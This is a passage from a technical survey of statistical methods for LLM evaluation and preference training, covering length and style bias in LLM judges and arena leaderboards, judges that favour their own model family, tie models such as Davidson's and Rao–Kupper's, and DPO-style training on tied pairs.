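| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Seven stronger judges | 1–3 each | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The five cheap judges at the top gained between 0.20 and 0.32. Only the first two had enough pools for their individual gains to reach significance, but the average gain across the five was also significant. The seven stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, could not improve because they already found all five. A fifteenth judge was too weak to rank the answers with or without the correction.

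A cruder method, which fits the plain model and then subtracts the part of each score that length predicts, did as well as the full model. Both had an average recall of 0.85 on the five biased judges. This makes sense because the formula for $\hat{c}$ is nearly the same regression.

"Length bias" may also be a misleading name, because the judges rewarded apparent substance rather than length itself. GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated version in every pair with equal content, but padding an answer with obvious filler counted against it.

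The correction lowered recall on two datasets where longer answers tended to rank higher. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, recall fell from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, which has seven answers per prompt, recall of the best two fell from 0.58 to 0.52. The Nectar result is weaker evidence that longer answers were better, because the reference ranking came from GPT-4, and its rankings may favor detailed answers.

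In simulations, the benefit shrank steadily as the correlation between quality and length rose, and turned into harm at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending mainly on how biased the judge was and how many answers were in the pool. This turning point cannot serve as a practical threshold, because computing the correlation requires already knowing the quality.

### A few trusted labels

One solution is to check the correction against outside information. Xu and colleagues collect a small set of pairs with trustworthy verdicts, from people or a stronger judge, and apply the correction only if the corrected fit agrees with those verdicts at least as often as the uncorrected fit does. They tested this on 60 pools, with 100 random draws of trusted labels for each.

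With five labels, the rule wrongly applied the correction in 2 of 6,000 trials. With ten or more it never did, though 60 pools are too few to rule out an error rate of up to 6%. The rule was much worse at identifying pools where the correction would help. With 40 labels, it applied the correction in 59% of trials from those pools, which raised average recall to 0.76. Always applying the correction would have raised it to 0.85.

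Forty labels from a strong judge cost about \$0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's comparisons, but developers can reuse the decision for similar tasks. The labels must also come from a source that doesn't share the cheap judge's bias. If the strong judge also favors padding, the rule won't remove the cheap judge's preference for it.

Researchers can also estimate the correction directly from trusted labels. Xu and colleagues used human verdicts to fit an adjustment for length and format on LLMBar, a benchmark with subsets in which the worse answer is superficially attractive. In one such subset, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 40% of the time, compared with 13% for people, and the adjustment raised its agreement with people from 58% to 86%. On ordinary pairs, where the judge and people favoured longer answers about equally often, agreement barely changed.

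### The same content at two lengths

The other solution changes what the judge compares. If each piece of content appears in a terse and a verbose version, and the analyst gives both versions the same quality score, the proof no longer applies, because one version's score cannot be raised by more than the other's. When the judge compares the two versions directly, the quality scores cancel and the log-odds are $c\,(x_{\text{verbose}} - x_{\text{terse}})$ plus or minus the order effect.

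Xu and colleagues measured how far the log-likelihood falls when $c$ differs from its best-fitting value by up to 1. A fall of about 2 is conventionally enough to reject a value of $c$.

| Pieces of content | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate score for each version | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One score per piece of content | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

Both rows use the same verdicts, so the improvement comes entirely from knowing that two versions have the same content, and the method is only as reliable as that knowledge. It is secure for the Moon overviews, because the added clauses were written to add no content. Equal content is harder to establish for natural answers, because a longer answer usually contains more.

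In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which used human raters, the output designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs. The researchers had the same model write new, long outputs and asked the original raters to compare them with the excellent ones. They concluded that this still did not separate length bias from quality. A model asked for a longer answer may also write a better or worse one.

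### When the scored item is a whole model

A leaderboard gives each model one score for all its answers, which vary in length. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time when A's answer is one unit longer (log-odds of 1.0) and 55% of the time when B's is one unit longer (log-odds of 0.2). The gap between the models is the average, 0.6, and the length coefficient is half the difference, 0.4. The same arithmetic separates order from quality. It would fail only if the difference in length were the same every time the two models were compared, for instance if each model always wrote the same number of words.

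*Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) introduced this adjustment, called style control, to Chatbot Arena. It accounts for answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each feature enters the model as the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, so a 20-token gap counts for far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

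The team behind *RSI Arena* had ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same base, then had visitors vote on the results in two rounds. They refitted the style coefficients each time:

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | *RSI Arena*, round 1 | *RSI Arena*, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

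A coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer longer by one standard deviation has 28% higher odds of winning. With about 800 votes in the first round and 1,100 in the second, the intervals are wide, but the list coefficients are clearly above the 2024 value. The coefficients are evidently specific to the voters and models in each sample. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a similar finding from August 2025, when the operators saw that style had different effects on search answers and returned to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model for the search leaderboard.

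Whether a ranking controls for style can decide which model wins. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, NVIDIA's own version of the model led the best agent-trained version by 1,182 points to 1,161 without style control. With style control, the two were almost level, at 1,095 and 1,094.

### What the estimate still assumes

The votes can be used to estimate how winning varies with length, but this relationship measures rater bias only if a given model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones. Suppose that, of the coefficient of 0.4 above, 0.2 is bias and 0.2 reflects longer answers being more complete. If A's answers are typically one unit longer than B's, the adjustment takes 0.4 off A's lead, including the 0.2 that A earned by giving more complete answers. LMSYS acknowledged this problem when it introduced the method, giving the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make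 an answer both longer and better.

Tone raises the same issue. Arena later also tried controlling for emoji and sentiment, and found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. It suggested that this reflects requests such as "Roast me", where the user wanted a harsh tone. Subtracting the effect of tone in such cases would penalise a model for following instructions.

The largest recent test gives little sign that adjusted rankings measure ability better. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The effects of features that occur together were hard to separate. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 27% higher odds of winning when the fit included no other style feature, 19% when it included the other formatting features, and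 11% when it also included length and language measures. Length was associated with 8.3% higher odds. The full adjustment moved 36 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the new order reflected capability better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings, which seems right because they measure different things.

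Dubois and colleagues have better evidence for LLM judges, from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares each model with a fixed baseline. One GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was asked to be concise or detailed. After the team estimated a length term and set the length difference to zero, the range narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking also rose, from 0.94 to 0.98. That ranking reflected human voters' own length preferences, so the higher correlation suggests that length affected the judge more than it affected the voters. It does not suggest that the adjusted scores are free of length effects.

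They also showed how the identification problem can return. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Every terrible answer was then very short, so the regression could attribute the losses to length. Adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%, and adding a penalty on the length coefficient reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%. The penalty acts as a prior, which was needed because the data could not separate length from quality, as with individual answers.

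### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also favour models from its own developer. Katoch and colleagues propose borrowing from psychometrics, the statistics of tests and examiners, and giving each judge $k$ an affinity $a_{ik}$ for each model $i$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j + b + a_{ik} - a_{jk})$$

Without further restrictions, the terms for each judge's affinity for each model have the same flaw as the length term. Adding 1 to a model's score and subtracting 1 from every judge's affinity for it changes no prediction. An analyst can require each model's affinities to average zero across the judges, but then any favouritism that all the judges share counts as quality.

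A single term for "same family as the judge" works better if the judges come from several families, because each model is then judged by some models from its own family and some from others. With only one judge, being in the judge's family is a fixed property of each model, so the proof applies again.

On MT-Bench, Katoch and colleagues estimated a same-family affinity of 0.411, enough for a model from the judge's family to win 60% of comparisons against an equally good model from another family. They also estimated a length coefficient of 0.163, with a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.268. They report no interval for the affinity, and it is unclear what identifies it. The paper describes the data as judged by GPT-4 but also reports variation between judges. If GPT-4 was the only judge, the penalty used in the fit determined the affinity estimate.

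The corrected ranking reversed the order of about one in ten pairs of models. Models from affiliated providers moved up the most, although removing favouritism should push them down. The other corrections may have outweighed the affinity term, but the paper does not explain the result. In simulations with 30 models, the full method recovered the true ranking from fewer comparisons than raw win rates or average scores did. Both are weak baselines, and a plain Bradley–Terry fit would have been a harder test.

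Comparing judges from different model families helps detect self-preference, but judges also differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones, which can look the same. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same set of models against the same GPT-4 baseline. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 gave it 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus 28.2%. Mistral Large also gave higher win rates than GPT-4 did to every other model that trailed the baseline, so self-preference can explain only part of the difference. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, with GPT-4 first.

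Arena can estimate one family effect from its votes. Since March 2026 it has turned a tenth of its one-model chats into contests between two randomly chosen models, and it found that voters favoured a model from the same organisation as the earlier replies. Arena added a term for this in May 2026 (*OSCAR* also has a family term). The same model sometimes shares an organisation with the earlier replies and sometimes doesn't, so the effect can be estimated separately from the model's score. It is less clear whether to remove the effect, because someone who chose to chat with one developer's model may like how that developer's models write.

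## Ties: what the models assume and what tied votes mean

The Bradley–Terry formula assigns ties zero probability, but raters often declare ties when they can. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed three arena datasets in which 30% to 40% of votes were draws. An analyst can either alter the votes to fit the formula or extend the formula to include ties as a third outcome.

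Experimenters first dealt with ties by altering the votes. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), a dissertation from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, lists the practices of the time. Some experimenters forbade ties, and others ignored them or divided them between the two items, equally or at random.

### Differences too small to notice

The dissertation's alternative, which Glenn and David published in 1960, changes one step of Thurstone's model. Thurstone's rater picks whichever item seems better at that moment, however slight the difference. Glenn and David's rater declares a tie whenever the difference between the two impressions lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Weng (1960), in *A Comparison of Two Scaling Procedures in Paired-Comparison Experiments Involving Ties*, writes out the probabilities. If the unit is the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions,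 and $d = s_i - s_j$, then

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \Phi(d - \tau), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \Phi(\tau - d) - \Phi(-\tau - d)$$

Rao and Kupper made the same change to the Bradley–Terry model in 1967. They reasoned that raters have a "threshold of sensory perception", as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) recounts. With a threshold of $\eta$ in log-odds,

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \sigma(d - \eta) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \theta e^{s_j}}, \qquad \theta = e^{\eta}$$

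and the tie takes whatever probability the two wins leave over. In effect, each item has to beat an opponent whose strength is $\theta$ times its real value. Two equal items tie with probability $(\theta - 1)/(\theta + 1)$, which is one third when $\theta = 2$.

If a rater notices only differences that reach some threshold, A can tie with B and B with C even though A beats C. For example, if the threshold is 1 and A, B and C have qualities of 1.6, 0.8 and 0, the rater will call A and B equal and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) counts this pattern as an inconsistency in LLM judges and discards prompts that produce too many such patterns and cycles. Some of the discarded verdicts may come from a judge that is consistent but cannot detect small differences.

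### Davidson's tie weight

Davidson's model of 1970 has no threshold. It starts from the choice axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which the odds of choosing one item over another depend only on those two items' strengths. Offering "tie" as a third answer should then leave the odds between the two items alone:

$$\frac{P(i \text{ wins})}{P(j \text{ wins})} = e^{s_i - s_j}$$

Davidson also wanted ties to be most common between equals, and so made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

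$$P(\text{tie}) = \nu \sqrt{P(i \text{ wins})\,P(j \text{ wins})}$$

Since the three probabilities must add up to one, these two conditions fix them all. The outcomes "$i$ wins", "$j$ wins" and "tie" have probabilities in the proportions

$$e^{s_i} \;:\; e^{s_j} \;:\; \nu\, e^{(s_i + s_j)/2}$$

Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, note that two items of equal strength tie with probability $\nu/(2+\nu)$, where $\nu$ is the tie parameter, so $\nu = 1$ again gives one third.

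*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) shows that Davidson's model splits into two stages. The rater first decides whether to name a winner, which is more likely when the gap between the items is large, and then picks the winner with the probabilities given by the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. Rao and Kupper's model does not split this way, because its threshold affects both whether there is a winner and the odds of each item being the winner.

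The table compares the models at $\nu = 1$ and $\theta = 2$, which give equal items the same tie rate in every model. "Decided odds" are the odds that the better item wins, excluding ties.

| Score gap | Davidson: win / tie / loss | Decided odds | Rao–Kupper: win / tie / loss | Decided odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 1.0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 51% / 31% / 19% | 2.7 | 58% / 27% / 16% | 3.7 |
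| 2 | 67% / 24% / 9% | 7.4 | 79% / 15% / 6% | 12.4 |

At a gap of 2, Davidson's model predicts 24% ties and the Rao–Kupper model predicts 15%, but most of this difference arises because the models measure the gap in different units. In Davidson's model, a gap of 2 gives the stronger item odds of 7.4 to 1 among decided votes. The Rao–Kupper model gives the same odds at a gap of 1.56, where it predicts 20% ties. This helps explain why Bradley found that the two models give very similar results in practice and called the choice between them "a matter of intuitive appeal". Leaderboards have enough votes to distinguish 20% from 24%, since 400 votes on one lopsided pair give its tie rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

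Position bias moves the point where ties are most common. If the order effect adds 0.5 to the first answer's log-odds, both models predict the most ties when the first answer is worse by the same amount, because the two answers then look equal to the judge. Identical answers are an exception. Zheng and colleagues' judges always called them tied, presumably because they recognised the repeated text.

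### Half a win each

The usual shortcut is to count a tie as half a win for each side and fit the plain Bradley–Terry model. Chess has long scored draws this way. After every game, the Elo system changes each player's rating in proportion to the difference between the actual score (1, ½ or 0) and the expected score.

Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, worked out which probability model would justify that update. If $v$ is the rating gap in log-odds, the probabilities have to be

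$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(v)^2, \qquad P(\text{draw}) = 2\,\sigma(v)\,\sigma(-v), \qquad P(\text{loss}) = \sigma(-v)^2$$

The half-win convention treats each game as if it consisted of two hidden Bradley–Terry contests, with a draw when the players win one each. Equal players then draw half their games. If the Bradley–Terry gap between two players is $v$, Davidson's model gives the same probabilities with $\nu = 2$ and a gap of $2v$, so the convention fixes the tie parameter at 2 and halves the scale.

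When the real tie rate is different, the convention still ranks the items sensibly. Firth and colleagues point out that the scores in Davidson's model depend on each item's wins plus half its ties, and on the total number of ties. So if every pair of items meets equally often, the fitted scores give the same ranking as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie. A plain Bradley–Terry fit that counts each tie as half a win also gives this ranking. The rankings can differ if some pairs meet more often than others.

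The sizes of the gaps do change. If the votes follow Davidson's model, the half-win gap is roughly the Davidson gap times the share of equal contests that have a winner. With $\nu = 1$, that share is two thirds, and a gap of 2 shrinks to 1.31. Gaps from two leaderboards with different tie rates are therefore in different units. The textbook standard error is also too large, because a half-point result varies less than a win or a loss. For equal items with one third ties, the excess is about 22%. The bootstrap avoids this error.

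### Dropping the ties

The other shortcut is to discard tied votes. If Davidson's model is right, this does not bias the scores, because the decided votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

How much precision is lost by dropping ties depends on the gap between the items. Bradley cites a proof by Hemelrijk that the sign test for whether two items are equal is most powerful when ties are dropped. This fits Davidson's model, in which ties between equal items give no information about which is better. But a tie is evidence that the gap is not large. With $\nu = 1$ and a gap of 2, dropping ties loses about a quarter of the information about the gap, provided that other pairs have already given a precise estimate of $\nu$.

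The methods disagree mainly about how much a tie should count as evidence of equality. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (Edwards, 2025) gives two possible records of 72 games between two players. In one, the first player wins 48 and loses 24. In the other, they win 32, lose 8 and draw 32. If each draw counts as half a win for each player, the score is 48–24 in both. The table shows each method's estimate of how many times stronger the first player is, $e^{s_1 - s_2}$.

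| Method | 48 wins, 0 draws, 24 losses | 32 wins, 32 draws, 8 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Half-wins | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Dropping draws | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Davidson | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Rao–Kupper | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Edwards objects to the 4.0, as the statistician H. A. David did earlier. Many draws suggest that two players are close in strength, but when there are only two players, the number of draws doesn't affect the gap that Davidson's model estimates between them. Edwards would first estimate the strengths, in a way consistent with counting draws as half-wins, and then fit the draw parameter.

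The objection is less serious than it looks. A ratio of 4 with $\nu = 2$ gives the same average score, two thirds of a point per game, as a ratio of 2 with no draws, so the two estimates describe equally successful players on different scales. Edwards concedes that scores from one dataset may still be meaningful relative to each other. When several players share one $\nu$, draws do pull their fitted scores together, because each draw also counts as half a win for the weaker player.

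### Evidence from older experiments

All three original papers tested their models on the same data, in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) reanalysed the original seven-point answers, which ran from strong preference for one ribbon through "no preference" to strong preference for the other. Three models fitted about equally well, with misfit statistics of 48.2, 49.8 and 54.8, where a correct model would average about 53. On a three-point scale, these would be Davidson's model, Rao and Kupper's, and Glenn and David's. Only 43 of the 300 answers were "no preference", so these data provide little evidence of how well the models fit when a third of votes are ties.

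Weng tested the Glenn–David model on 16 further experiments, 12 on colour differences and four on food products. The model failed in seven of them, on a test that should reject a correct model one time in ten. Chance would explain one or two failures. The test could not show whether the threshold assumption was wrong or some other assumption, such as a single scale.

*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022), which ranks machine-learning methods by their results on many datasets, found that Davidson's model did significantly worse than the shortcuts of removing ties or converting them to wins and losses. It did worse both on a measure of expected predictive accuracy and in checks against simulated data, which the paper calls unexpected. The comparison may be unfair, because predicting wins, losses and ties is harder than predicting only wins and losses, and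 the accuracy measure is comparable only between models of the same outcomes.

### Do arena draws mean that two models are equal?

Tang and colleagues asked whether a draw on a leaderboard gives much information about the two models. They used 106,000 votes on text models, 24,000 on search systems and 30,000 on models that read images. They went through each dataset in time order, predicting each vote from the current ratings and then updating them. They ran each of four rating systems twice, once normally and once without updating the ratings after draws. Both versions still had to predict draws, and did so whenever the two ratings were close enough.

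| Rating system | Average relative gain in accuracy from skipping draws |
|---|---|
| Elo | 3.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, updated vote by vote | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 0.5% |

Skipping rating updates on draws helped Elo on the image models most, raising the share of votes predicted correctly from 42.8% to 45.1%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come simply from updating less often. Skipping draws also improved the trade-off between predicting draws and predicting winners.

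GPT-4.1 then rated the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely on those with a subjectivity of 0. The other difficulty and subjectivity ratings made no significant difference, except that the most subjective prompts had fewer draws. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered. Draws were a little rarer, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate, only in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps.

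Tang and colleagues conclude that draws mostly reflect the prompt rather than the equality of the models. Their results are good evidence against the usual draw update, but weaker evidence against tie models, since the study did not fit Davidson's model or Rao and Kupper's. The closest system to a tie model in the study was TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for matching Xbox players. It uses a threshold and normal noise, like Glenn and David's model, and it gained the least from skipping draws, with accuracy on the search data rising from 46.86% to 46.90%. The other systems may therefore have gained partly because they handle draws crudely. Tang and colleagues suggest that Elo's large gain may also come from its failure to track how uncertain each rating is.

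Accuracy is also a poor measure of a tie model. If equally good AI models draw a third of the time, a draw is never the single most likely result between unequal ones, so a tie model with perfect probabilities would never predict a draw. Held-out log loss is a better measure because it scores the probabilities themselves.

The weak link between draws and rating gaps is also consistent with Davidson's model. With $\nu = 1$, the tie rate falls only from 33.3% for equal models to 32.6% at a gap of 0.5 and 30.7% at a gap of 1. If most votes are between models this close, the draw rate should barely change with the gap. Tang and colleagues group the gaps by percentile rather than by size, so their analysis does not show whether draws fall more slowly than the model predicts.

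The finding about prompts is a bigger problem, because both kinds of tie model use one tie parameter for all votes, though sports statisticians have also let it depend on the players' strength. Easy prompts may produce more draws because voters are less willing to name a winner, which would mean a higher tie parameter, or because the answers are closer in quality, which would mean a smaller gap. The decided votes could distinguish these explanations. If voters are only more reluctant, the stronger model should win the same share of decided votes on easy prompts as on others. If the answers are closer, its share should move towards half.

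Whether a leaderboard should drop draws depends partly on why they occur. If two models answer easy questions equally well, those draws accurately reflect how the models compare on a large part of what people ask. Dropping them gives more weight to prompts where the models differ. This may better predict the next decided vote, but it exaggerates how much a typical user would gain by switching models.

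### "Both good" and "both bad"

A voter may call two answers tied because both are excellent or because both are useless. Arena has a separate button for "both are bad", but Tang and colleagues give all draws the same label, as their rating systems require. Very hard prompts did not produce significantly more or fewer draws than average, but the shared label could hide an increase in "both bad" votes offset by a decrease in "both good" ones.

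A model built only on score differences treats "both good" and "both bad" votes the same way. An analyst could split Davidson's $\nu$ into one parameter for each, but the fitted scores would be identical to those from pooled ties, because the split would be the same for every pair of models compared.

Separating "both good" ties from "both bad" ties adds information about the absolute level of quality, which ordinary comparisons cannot identify. An analyst could let the odds of "both good" over "both bad" rise with the average score of the two models and fall with the difficulty of the prompt. Zero on the scale could then be the point at which a tied pair is equally likely to get either verdict. This would also be useful in reward modelling, where comparisons within a prompt do not show whether the preferred response was any good.

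However, the zero point would depend on the voters' standards. People who are used to better models probably call more answers bad, so a fixed level of quality could move down the scale over the years even if the models being compared stayed the same.

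## Training reward models and policies on tied pairs

Developers who train language models on preferences usually discard tied pairs. Meta's Llama 3 team removed pairs of similar responses before running DPO, and the Qwen2 team sampled several responses per prompt and kept only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Yet a tie is evidence that two responses deserve nearly equal scores, and developers can use a tie model to train on that evidence.

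### From a tie probability to a loss

Because the reward-model loss is a negative log-likelihood, training on ties requires only a formula for the probability of a tie. Let $d = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$ be the gap between two rewards. In the Rao–Kupper model, with threshold $\eta$ and $\theta = e^\eta$, a pair that $y_1$ won contributes $-\log \sigma(d - \eta)$ to the loss, and a tied pair contributes

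$$-\log\big[(\theta^2 - 1)\,\sigma(d - \eta)\,\sigma(-d - \eta)\big]$$

The DPO version replaces each reward with DPO's log-ratio reward. This works because tie models also use only the difference between two rewards.

Training changes $d$ in proportion to the slope of the log-probability. For a Rao–Kupper tie, that slope is $\sigma(\eta - d) - \sigma(\eta + d)$. It is zero when the rewards are equal and negative when $y_1$ has the higher reward, so each update moves the two rewards closer together. In Davidson's model, the slope for a tie is ½ minus the expected score of $y_1$, as in the Elo update after a draw.

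The table shows the slope for a tied pair under five treatments. Positive numbers push $y_1$ further ahead.

| Treatment of the tie | $d = 0$ | $d = 1$ | $d = 2$ | $d = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Record $y_1$ as the winner | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Half a win each, plain Bradley–Terry | 0 | −0.23 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Davidson, $\nu = 2$ | 0 | −0.12 | −0.23 | −0.38 |
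| Rao–Kupper, $\theta = 3$ | 0 | −0.37 | −0.67 | −0.94 |

Counting a tie as half a win for each response also pulls their rewards together, so this effect is not specific to tie models. The Rao–Kupper model also treats decided pairs differently, so its loss trains a different model even on data without ties. At $d = 0$ with $\theta = 3$, the slope for a win is 0.75, compared with 0.5 in the plain model, so the winner has to lead by more before the slope falls to the same level.

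In DPO, a reward gap of zero means that the ratio of the two responses' probabilities is the same as in the reference model, not that the responses are equally likely. If the reference model is twice as likely to write $y_1$ as $y_2$, training on a tie pushes the new model toward that same 2-to-1 ratio, which keeps it near its starting point.

### Translation and summarisation

Jinghong Chen and colleagues at Cambridge tested both tie models in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. For translation, they had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summarisation, they first ran DPO on all the data. Then, for each prompt, they treated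 the pair with the smallest reward gap as a tie, so about 15% of pairs were ties.

Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring response as the winner, made the results worse at nearly every distance from the reference model. Using either tie model instead gave results about as good as DPO on clear pairs alone, and the trained model stayed closer to the reference.

The team also checked the implied rewards on held-out pairs of Chinese–English translations, half of them tied. The table gives the results with $\beta = 0.1$. The first three rows use the Rao–Kupper formula to classify each pair as a win or a tie, and the last row uses Davidson's.

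| Training | Clear pairs classified correctly | Ties classified correctly | Average gap, clear pairs | Spread of gaps, ties (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| DPO, with ties | 72.0% | 62.1% | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, with ties | 74.5% | 71.7% | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Davidson, with ties | 79.6% | 67.9% | 4.6 | 2.0 |

Ordinary DPO gave tied translations very different rewards. Both tie models shrank the reward gaps in tied pairs much more than in pairs with a clear preference, so they did more than rescale the rewards.

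This is good evidence that ordinary DPO mishandles near-equal pairs labelled with a winner. It is weaker evidence for tie models, because Chen and colleagues did not try the half-win loss. They also used BLEURT both to label the translations and to grade the final systems. Their clear pairs were the extremes of 32 attempts, with nothing in between, whereas pairs judged by people are rarely so neatly divided.

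### Does ignoring ties distort the rewards?

If raters have no tie option, they must break ties somehow. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what this does to the rewards. They assume that the true verdicts follow the Rao–Kupper model and that a rater who sees no difference flips a coin. The rater then chooses $y_1$ with probability $P(y_1 \text{ wins}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie})$. With unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry fit matches this probability exactly, so its gap $\hat d$ satisfies

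$$\sigma(\hat d) = P(y_1 \text{ wins}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie})$$

Inserting the Rao–Kupper formulas and solving gives

$$\hat d = d + \log\frac{2\theta + (1 + \theta^2)\,e^{-d}}{1 + \theta^2 + 2\theta\, e^{-d}}$$

The logarithm always has the opposite sign to $d$, so the fit understates every gap, by at most $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$.

The formula shrinks the gaps between responses without changing their order, and it shrinks them more when ties are more common. If equally good responses tie a fraction $T$ of the time, small gaps shrink by a fraction $T^2$. When $T$ is one third, small gaps shrink by 11% and no gap shrinks by more than 0.22. With $\theta = 5$, the value that Liu, Ge and Zhu use in most of their experiments, equally good responses tie 67% of the time, small gaps shrink by 44%, and no gap shrinks by more than 0.96.

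The result also depends on the assumption that raters choose at random when forced to break a tie. If they instead follow the slight impression that fell below their threshold, the Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly and the bias disappears. Real raters probably choose at random in some cases and follow a slight impression in others.

Liu, Ge and Zhu also propose a correction for datasets without ties, but it seems backwards as they describe it. Forced labels reflect the smaller gap $\hat d$, so if a network is meant to output $d$, the algorithm should shrink that gap before applying the Bradley–Terry formula, but theirs enlarges it. The method still raised a tiny model's accuracy on held-out preferences from 53% to 60%. A larger model trained with it won 56% of decided comparisons against ordinary DPO when Llama 3 was the judge and 54% when Qwen2 was. If the correction is backwards, these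 gains must come from some other change in the training signal.

To test actual ties, the researchers had Llama 3 and Qwen2 judge whether the two responses were equally good in each of about 160,000 pairs from Anthropic's preference data. Llama 3 labeled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 labeled 3,553, or roughly 0.5% and 2%. Because so few ties would hardly affect training, the researchers built smaller datasets with varying shares of ties. The tie-aware version's win rate against ordinary DPO rose with the share of ties, and was well above 50% when every pair was a tie.

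DPO starts from the reference model, where every gap is zero, and a tied pair with a gap of zero produces no update. Training on ties alone should therefore leave the model unchanged. That last result suggests that the reference model beat a model trained on forced labels for near-equal pairs. This is a reason to distrust those labels, but it does not show that the model learned anything from ties.

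### TODO: ties or just a margin?

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of the Rao–Kupper version of DPO, which they call Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization (*TODO*). They used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scores each response, and counted equal scores as ties, which made about 17% of its pairs ties. They trained two models on sets of 20,000 pairs with different shares of ties and had GPT-4 Turbo grade the models' answers to the MT-Bench questions out of ten.

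| Ties in training data | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 6.46 | 6.35 | 6.20 | 6.14 |
| Mistral-7B, TODO | 6.74 | 6.62 | 6.41 | 6.24 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 6.69 | 6.52 | 6.73 | 6.71 |
| Llama 3 8B, TODO | 6.74 | 6.67 | 6.91 | 6.69 |

With Mistral, TODO beat DPO by the most when the data contained no ties. In that case TODO is DPO with a margin, which requires the winner to lead by an extra 0.5. Adding ties steadily lowered TODO's score, though this may be because each tie replaced a decided pair. Llama 3 did best with 20% ties, but MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so a difference of 0.2 could easily be noise. In a separate comparison graded by GPT-4o, TODO no longer beat DPO on Mistral without ties, scoring 5.85 to DPO's 5.94.

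The most relevant test used human votes from Chatbot Arena. Making 17% of the training pairs ties lowered DPO's accuracy on decided test pairs from 77.5% to 76.3% and raised TODO's from 76.8% to 78.5%. These TODO figures match the appendix results for a threshold of 0.1. With the threshold of 0.5 used in the main experiments, adding ties raised TODO's accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.9%. If the test set had about 1,500 pairs, like the one for UltraFeedback, each accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point. The ties may have helped TODO a little, but the size of the gain depends on the threshold, which is set by hand.

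### Video reward models

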